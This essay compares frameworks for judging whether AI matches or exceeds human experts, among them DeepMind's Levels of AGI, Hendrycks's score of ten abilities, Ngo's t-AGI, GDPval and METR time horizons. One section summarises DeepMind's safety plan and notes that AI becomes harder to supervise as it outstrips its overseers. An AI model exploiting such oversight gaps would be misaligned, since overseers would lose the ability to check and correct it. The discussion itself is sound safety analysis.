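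"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow its own rule of comparing AI systems with people who have the relevant skill. It rates DALL-E 2 as expert because the program makes better images than most people can draw. It is much less clear that DALL-E 2 was better than 90% of people who can draw well, since it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. The paper does describe its ratings as approximate, and says that firm ones would need a standard set of tasks, which it does not propose.

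Building such a test would be expensive, because the higher percentiles need many skilled people for every task. If testers pick 100 surgeons at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the top 1%, so an AI that beat all 100 could still be below the exceptional level. Hundreds of surgeons would give a better estimate, but the testers would need equally large samples for other professions, such as tax lawyers.

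### How many tasks a system must pass

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on "most" cognitive tasks, even if it does worse on others. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on nine tasks and at the 20th on a tenth. Under the "most tasks" rule, it is exceptional, one level below superintelligence. If the rule were "all tasks", it would drop three levels to emerging, because the 20th percentile is below competent. Averaging the ten percentiles gives 91.1, which would make it expert.

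Morris and colleagues do not specify the required share. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. The invented system would be exceptional under a 90% rule but only emerging under any stricter one.

What the tenth task is also matters a great deal. Few people will care if the system is bad at crosswords, but if it is bad at noticing its own mistakes, somebody has to check everything it does in the other nine tasks, and it cannot replace a research team of the kind Karnofsky's feedback loop requires. Morris and colleagues suggest that some abilities, such as learning new skills, might be required at certain levels. They also worry about the order in which systems gain abilities, because one that masters chemical engineering before it can reason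 well about ethics may be dangerous whatever its overall rating.

Two people who agree on every test result can thus disagree about the level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) traces many disputes about AGI to such choices. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much effort and access each side gets, and those choices largely determine whether a system meets the description.

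In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to dividing AI systems into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI's impact requires knowing how general it is. Their scale separates a system that has mastered one game from a system that has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games. DeepMind's scale classes both as narrow. It might also class as narrow a system that could do all the work of a pharmaceutical laboratory and nothing else, though such a system could change medicine more than a competent general system would.

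One remedy is to publish the share of tasks passed alongside the label. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* defines a similar figure, coverage, as the fraction of task families in which the AI beats expert teams by the required margin. Readers would still need to know which families the AI failed.

### Where the percentiles stop

Percentiles rank people, so they cannot measure how far a system is above the top-ranked person. Suppose the best security researcher in the world can find 20 flaws in a large program in a week, one AI finds 21, and another finds 2,000. Both AIs outperform 100% of humans, so DeepMind's scheme labels both superhuman and has no higher level for the second. Yet the first is worth about as much as one more excellent researcher, while the second could change who wins a conflict between countries. If the size of the gap is what makes AI transformative,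 the levels cannot distinguish transformative systems from other superhuman ones.

The gap between expert and superhuman can be quite different for different skills. If ability at a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile, where expert level begins, is about 1.3 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the median. The best of a thousand people is typically about 3.2 above it, and the best of a million about 4.9. The gap is then about 2 standard deviations for a skill that a thousand people have and 3.6 for a skill that a million people have. Real abilities often don't follow a bell curve, but the best person still tends to be further from the rest when more people practise the skill.

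Showing that a system is better than everyone is also hard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind framework, notes that the uncertainty around the maximum score in a human sample is difficult to quantify. One more participant could raise that maximum. In Go, an amateur with the right trick beat a program that was stronger than any professional in ordinary play, so even in a single well-studied game it can be unclear whether a program is better than everyone.

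The "superhuman" label is too easy to earn on tasks that nobody can do well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. People have almost no ability to do either, so even a barely useful system would outperform everyone.

### Rapid change below expert level

Morris and colleagues wrote that competent AGI, which is one level below expert and three below superhuman, "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". If they are right, rapid change could begin before AI reaches the expert level, and a government that waited for superhuman AI before acting would be late.

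A system at DeepMind's competent level, the 50th percentile, is at least as good as half of the people who have a skill, and one at the expert level, the 90th, is at least as good as nine-tenths of them. Going from expert to superhuman means overtaking only the last tenth. An employer who wants ordinary work done to an ordinary standard has little reason to wait for a superhuman system if a lesser one is cheap and reliable enough. In surgery and similar professions, the median practitioner is already an expert in the everyday sense, so DeepMind's competent level is close to the first reading of the threshold, in which AI becomes transformative by matching experts.

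This is an argument against placing the transformative line inside the gap, but it isn't conclusive. Morris and colleagues wrote only "may" and offered no model or data. Rapid social change could also fall well short of an industrial revolution. They associated mass job displacement with expert AGI, and matched OpenAI's definition of AGI (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) to the exceptional level. They thus expected a different kind of change at each stage of the scale. The top tenth of practitioners may also matter more in science than in accounting, if a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries.

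Events since 2023 have also complicated the order of the levels. Genewein and colleagues (2026) described current models as already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to be AGI. By that judgement, AI had not yet reached the competent level overall when it was already proving theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, likewise describe models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. They propose publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

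If AI's abilities stay this uneven, the first system to become competent at most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. It would then have to improve only on the tasks where it lagged, so it could pass through the expert and exceptional levels quickly. An observer who expected three separate stages, with time to prepare between them, might see them arrive almost together.

### The exceptional level in DeepMind's safety plan

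In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how DeepMind means to keep AI from seriously harming humanity. They planned for one of the levels, exceptional AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Google DeepMind used the exceptional level only as an illustration and did not claim that danger begins there. In its view, nobody can name one level at which the risks will appear, because different abilities make different harms possible. Its plan against misuse relies on tests for particular dangerous abilities, each with its own threshold. An AI that could help someone attack a power grid would call for safeguards even if it was hopeless at most other work.

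The level mainly limits the scope of the plan. Shah and colleagues include AI agents, AI that does research on AI much as human researchers do, and systems with some concepts that unaided people find hard to understand. They postpone superintelligence because it would probably have abilities that nobody can yet foresee. They consider this reasonable because they expect no large jumps in general ability as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. Developers should therefore see each new problem in weaker systems before it becomes severe in stronger ones.

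That assumption is about progress relative to inputs, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues think a feedback loop like Karnofsky's is plausible, and it would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Even if the steps from exceptional to superhuman were small, they could then come too quickly for people to use the warning. Shah and colleagues propose having AI do more of the safety research as well.

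Shah and colleagues also give a good reason to care about the size of the gap, not just whether AI has crossed it. They see nothing in current methods that would stop AI at human level, and they expect AI to become harder to supervise as its abilities further exceed its overseers'. They therefore want AI systems to help people judge the work of other AIs. They think this could work when the AI is moderately more capable than its overseers, even if it would fail with superintelligence.

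For this purpose, however, the gap that matters is between the AI and the person checking its work, who is seldom the best in the world. A reviewer of average skill may be unable to judge an AI's code long before the AI outperforms the top programmers. Some work is also much easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof written so that a computer can verify each step. The danger in a given gap therefore depends on the overseer and the task, so comparing the AI with the best experts gives only a rough idea of it.

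### AGI and superintelligence in DeepMind's later report

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues drop the middle of the scale and define only AGI and superintelligence. They justify such broad categories with the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence as average success across all the tasks a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. On a continuous scale like this, the exact position of each line matters less than the large distance between them. Two broad categories are enough for the paper's subject, which is how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence, but they would not help a regulator decide whether a particular system has crossed a line.

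They equate their AGI, which matches the median human, with competent AGI, but competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult. The median human knows almost no tax law, so a system that was useless at tax law could pass their test on that task and fail the 2023 test. Burnell and colleagues use a third group, adults with at least an upper secondary education, so DeepMind's researchers have defined "human level" in three ways within three years.

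Genewein and colleagues set the standard for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, which is roughly the effort of a whole specialised research field. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work. A superintelligence must also finish in a tenth of the time or less, and do so on virtually every kind of task. AlphaFold, which the 2023 scheme rates as superhuman in one field, does not come close to qualifying.

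They chose a standard this high partly to avoid arguing about whether a superintelligence is one system or many, since it might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. But nobody could run the comparison, and they concede that the standard would lead to completely impractical benchmarks. People might therefore fail to recognise a superintelligence, especially if they gave it only everyday tasks.

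Expert-relative thresholds concern the range between the median person and a whole research field, which includes the typical professional, the best person alive and every team smaller than a field. Systems at expert level across the board fall in this range, and Genewein and colleagues don't divide it further because their report does not need finer distinctions. AI could surpass all of these people and teams without reaching superintelligence as the report defines it, and might well transform the economy before it does.

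AI might also reach superintelligence without any single system crossing the gap. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which individual systems stop improving near human level while computing power keeps growing. Developers could then run millions of copies, which might divide up problems as companies and markets do. To show how quickly this workforce could grow, they cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Human researchers take years to train, but a company could increase the number of AI systems doing research by about that factor within hours by taking computing power from other work.

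This would work better for research that divides easily among thousands of workers than for research in which each step has to wait for the one before. Experiments also take time, however many researchers there are. But where copies can usefully work together, large numbers of expert-level AIs could have effects that people usually expect only from superhuman AI. A test that compared one copy with one expert would not measure this.

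Genewein and colleagues also consider whether superintelligence differs from expertise in kind. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field, and creating a new way of thinking. In their view, AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, belong mostly to the first two, and the third may be the mark of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has proposed a related test of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could arrive at general relativity. A percentile would not show the difference, because most skilled physicists have never created a new way of thinking either.

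### Human performance as a moving target

Hassabis's test has a fixed date, and so does the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology so that better tools do not keep raising the threshold. The percentiles in the 2023 levels have no fixed date, so the performance they require can change. Suppose a system outperformed 92% of programmers in 2023 and has not changed since. If most programmers now work with newer AI tools, it might outperform only 40% of them, and its label would drop from expert to emerging even though it can do everything it could before. The required performance could also fall. Morris and colleagues list the loss of human skills as a risk of relying on AI, and if programmers forget how to work unaided, a system could outperform unaided programmers more easily.

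A human standard fixed at one date is better for tracking progress, because any change in the result comes from the AI, while a current standard is better for deciding whether to use the AI. Morris and colleagues, for example, say a self-driving car is usefully compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that driver is the alternative to the car. A fixed standard is hard to apply to new tasks, because today's experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. It works best where people left a record, such as chess ratings or a list of problems they had failed to solve.

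Genewein and colleagues considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and reject it for two reasons. It could set a far higher bar than their own definition, because people might still add something to AI that was already well beyond them. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people would be obsolete, when they would still have to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile.

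The rejected definition has a practical advantage. Testers could give the same problems to the AI alone and to the AI working with people, and measure how much the people add, which is often easier than finding the best expert in the world. But AI would probably become transformative well before it met this definition. Karnofsky's feedback loop can start once research no longer has to wait for people, even if people could still improve the results.

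Each of these definitions measures AI against people. Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point, because human abilities are a specialised set that evolution happened to favour. They would measure how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that people cannot do. Such a measure would not change when people got better tools, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

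## Scoring general intelligence instead of comparing with experts

DeepMind's levels compare AI with people who have a particular skill. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 others, leaves professional skills aside and tests the mental abilities that almost every adult uses, such as remembering, reasoning and seeing. It gives an AI a score from 0 to 100%. A system that scores 100% matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and counts as AGI. If such a score is easier to obtain and agree on than a comparison with experts, there is less reason to use experts as the standard.

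### Ten abilities and one score

The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition. For over a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and used a statistical method, factor analysis, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as working memory above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of this kind for AI and made each of ten broad abilities worth 10 points out of 100.

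| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
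| Long-term memory storage | recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil, answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | read a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition lists tasks, and anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. This means the definition doesn't depend on one dataset that a company could train its model on, but also that two graders can reach different totals.

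The standard is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. One sample question is to find the *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1. Many people with degrees couldn't solve it, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical graduate.

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the models that proved famous theorems that autumn have no official score. In the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps. They thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring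 above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

Other general scores do cover 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. But the index compares models only with one another, so the rise of about 12 points doesn't measure how much closer AI has come to matching an educated adult.

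### What a total can hide

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system earns 9 points out of 10 on each of ten abilities, while another earns full marks on nine but zero on the tenth, storing new memories. Both score 90%, but the second would forget today's work by tomorrow. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

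Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total that uses a family of averages:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Negative values of *p* penalize low scores even more. Fourati's final score is the average of *M* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's total in the current version of the definition.

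This score has its own weakness, since it depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati puts in place of each zero to make the formula work. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% with Fourati's floor of one-millionth, but it would be about 39% with a floor of 1%, which few tests could distinguish from zero.

A high threshold solves part of the problem without a new formula. A system above 95% has lost fewer than 5 points in total, so it must have scored more than half the points for each of the ten abilities. But it could still fail completely at a narrower skill. Avoiding invented facts is worth 4 points, so a system that constantly made things up could in principle score 96%. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as musical judgement, which includes telling which of two notes is higher.

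### DeepMind's ten faculties

A March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind divides cognition into ten faculties and scores each separately instead of giving a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Testers would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the AI and to a large, representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would then report the share of the sample that the AI outperformed in each faculty.

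This method compares AI with people who took the test, instead of with a grader's idea of an educated adult. Most people would fail to score above the median on all ten faculties, though Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does so as able to match at least half of the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. The real share is larger because human abilities tend to rise together.

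So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems, and report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind launched a public competition to build new tests when they announced the framework. Researchers still have to show how much a weakness in any one faculty matters in real work.

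The two frameworks may disagree about a system that relies on tools. Suppose an AI agent keeps notes in a file and reads them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and would probably credit it with some memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as feeding a model a very long text to make up for its lack of lasting memory. They think these hide the weakness, since the workaround is expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. An employer might accept any method of remembering that kept working for the whole length of a job.

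Both frameworks also take their categories from research on people, and those categories may not suit AI. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without drawing on the psychological literature, which already defines the term. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight language models. Grouping the tasks by the mental abilities they test in people predicted the models' results no better than grouping them at random. This evidence is limited because the models were not the strongest available. If the result holds for stronger models, a single "memory" score may combine abilities that are largely unrelated in AI.

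### Why compare AI with experts

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2023 that AI should be compared with experts. Most people have had so little practice at skilled tasks such as coding or chess that beating them means very little. For the same reason, DeepMind's levels count only people who have the skill. Experts have practised for years, so their performance shows roughly what people can do when they try.

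There are also two practical reasons to compare AI with experts. Experts do the work whose automation would change the economy or speed up research, so matching them is more closely tied to those effects than solving a maze is. They also produce things like diagnoses, contracts and working programs, which employers and clients already judge every day.

Ngo's objection is strongest against tests that compare AI with all adults on specialised skills. It is weaker against *A Definition of AGI*, because most of its tasks use skills that ordinary adults have practised all their lives, such as reading, recognising objects and remembering a story. These tasks don't require a comparison with experts, and it isn't clear who would count as one.

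### Measuring AI by the time experts need

Ngo proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it outperforms most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. The table gives some of Ngo's examples.

| Time *t* | Tasks on which the AI must outperform most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising an object, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
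| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | reviewing a scientific paper, developing a new app |
| 1 month | supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | almost everything |

The scale stops at about a year because people can usually divide longer projects into parts. Ngo chose time as the measure because staying on course over a long task is hard even for people, and because long tasks are expensive to train on. In 2023 Ngo judged that AI was already a 1-second AGI, close to a 1-minute AGI, and a couple of years from a 1-hour AGI. Researchers have since measured related "time horizons" on particular sets of tasks.

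A second number extends the scale beyond individual experts. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together for a year. DeepMind's later standard for superintelligence, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, fits on the same scale with a longer *t* and a much smaller *n*. With values in between, the scale can distinguish systems that can replace a person, a team or a company, which DeepMind's report did not do. It can also measure how far AI is above a single expert, which percentiles can't.

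However, the same *n* can represent a large lead in some tasks and a small one in others. A thousand people can search a large program for flaws much faster than one person can, but a thousand chess players conferring over a move may be little better than the best of them.

Ngo also expected that the first AI to match experts on tasks of a given length would be far better than any human on tasks a hundred times shorter. An AI at expert level on eight-hour tasks would then be clearly superhuman on five-minute tasks. If that is right, AI crosses the gap between expert and superhuman performance on short tasks first and on longer tasks later, rather than all at once.

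Testing for *t*-AGI takes more time and expert work as *t* grows. A test of 1-month AGI with 100 tasks and three experts per task would use 300 months of expert work, or 25 years. A test of 1-year AGI would take at least a year to run, and by then developers would have released several newer models. The definition also refers to "most cognitive tasks" without listing them, so testers have to choose the tasks, as they do for a general test.

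### The case for general tests

When a person passes a law exam, a firm can assume they will probably also do things the exam didn't test, such as remember clients from one week to the next, notice when an instruction makes no sense, and learn the firm's filing system. These assumptions are usually safe because, as Fourati notes, people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. AI's abilities can be much more uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but scored zero for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

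An AI that passes a professional exam may have shown little about whether it can do the rest of the job. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) treat matching human performance in one field, such as coding or translation, as direct evidence only of specialised competence. They point out that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade, yet nobody calls it AGI.

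Even exams written by experts may be a poor way to compare AI with experts. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. OpenAI's best model scored only 8% when the exam came out in early 2025, but that score reflected this selection as well as the model's knowledge.

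General learning may also matter more than any fixed set of skills. Fletcher and Khan cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A developer can get a high score on a known task by using enough training data, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. An AI that matched experts in fifty occupations might still be useless in the fifty-first. If it could learn any occupation as fast as a person, it could eventually do all of them, including ones that don't exist yet. Karnofsky's feedback loop needs something like this ability to learn, because research keeps producing tasks that nobody has done before.

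Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this kind of learning. In the latest, ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that both the test and real work involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. But the results depend heavily on the software around the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are correct for the systems that produced them, so it is hard to say whether the model learns almost perfectly or only quite well.

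A general test can also fail to predict economic changes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can carry out all of AI research and development without people. Such a system could start Karnofsky's loop even if it couldn't judge musical notes or fold shapes mentally. A missing ability matters only if the work requires it, and a test built around human cognition doesn't show which abilities the work requires.

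### Which approach is more practical

A general test is the cheaper way to cover a wide range of abilities, because ordinary adults are easier to recruit than surgeons or tax lawyers and most tests of general abilities take minutes. For a single job, comparing AI with experts is more practical. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans can test it on old scans whose outcomes are known and compare the AI's answers with those of the hospital's radiologists. It would learn much less from a score for visual processing. The low cost of general scores hasn't led to regular use, given that the best-known one has no published results for 2026.

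Agreement is a clearer reason to prefer comparison with experts, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that it had arrived. According to AGI Society, neither specified a definition or test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. Even precise definitions lead to different answers. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, against several families of definition, the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held under definitions that count performance on tasks, but not under those that use psychological tests or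 measure learning. One person did all the scoring, but the disagreement is easy to see in GPT-5, which outperforms most adults at mathematics but remembers nothing new.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to settle whether AGI had been reached, but they chose to avoid the question. 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that their October 2025 contract required an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement of AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft, along with some of Microsoft's access to research. In April 2026 the companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, not general mental abilities, so the episode is evidence against any threshold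 that covers nearly all tasks, including a broad one based on experts. People can agree that an AI reads scans better than radiologists far more easily than they can agree that it outperforms experts at "most" tasks.

A general score is seriously limited as an early warning because it stops rising at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so that part of its score couldn't reflect any of the progress that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. Knowing when AI will pass the best mathematicians, virologists or hackers requires comparing it with them, and a scale such as *t*-AGI can show it getting closer.

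General tests are better than comparisons with experts at warning of changes that would affect many professions at once. An AI that can't retain what it learns is at a disadvantage in any project that takes weeks, whether in law, engineering or medical research. If long-term memory storage rose from zero to the human level within a year, AI might become able to take on long projects in all of these fields at about the same time. Comparisons with experts would reveal this one profession at a time, and probably later than a direct test of memory.

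## Tests that set AI against working professionals

Comparing AI with experts one job at a time requires recruiting the experts, giving both sides the same work and scoring it fairly. Four projects have done some or all of this, for office work, software, AI research and theoretical physics. Their results range from AI falling a little short of experienced professionals to AI succeeding where the experts had made mistakes. The projects used very different experts and conditions, which probably explains some of that range.

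### Office work judged by other professionals

*GDPval*, an OpenAI paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), tests AI on professional work from 44 occupations. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that produce more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and designs. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

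For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation ranked an AI's work against a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. This is slightly further from equality than 47.6% suggests, because ties count for both sides. If two equally good professionals tied a tenth of the time, each would win or tie 55% of their comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the score mainly shows how capable AI was that year.

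A win in GDPval means AI did better than one experienced professional on one task. This is close to what an employer wants to know, and it is a relevant test if AI becomes transformative by matching experts. A win can't show whether AI is better than the best person in the occupation, who probably didn't take part.

The conditions favoured AI because each task came with a complete written brief. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised software or talking to co-workers, and found that performance fell when the models had less context. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

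Work inside a real organisation seems harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is a single employer applying its own standard, but the result suggests that a model can score high on well-specified tasks without being ready for the whole job.

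### The length of task that AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes an expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert hours, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

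METR first pays specialists to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person finishes in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Each AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the AI's time horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an AI with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks.

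GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of leading models has doubled every four months. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days, with its existing tasks.

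The limit came from a lack of human timings as well as a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) released a new version for METR, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

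A long time horizon on METR's tests is a weaker achievement than Ngo's *t*-AGI, which has to outperform most experts who are given time *t* on most kinds of task. METR requires success only half the time, in a few technical fields. Its experts also start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster.

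Figures from inside AI companies suggest that this matters a lot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which rests on a general index of capability, and part from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, but it is hard to explain a factor of 33 entirely this way.

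Other problems are statistical. METR uses only successful attempts, so a task that one expert finishes in 3 hours and three others abandon counts as a 3-hour task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026), however, estimated that correcting for uncertain human times might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

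These errors matter less for a threshold than their size suggests. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the estimated date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months, which still matters to a government that needs a year to pass a law.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.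 Time horizons can rank systems and show a trend, but they can't measure the size of the gap between expert and superhuman performance.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested only how well people and AI models choose and interpret experiments, not how well they code them. Each participant, human or AI, described an experiment in words, and the same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The eight open-ended tasks came from AI research, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip for training AI.

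The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the computing time the experts and the AI needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the AI has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

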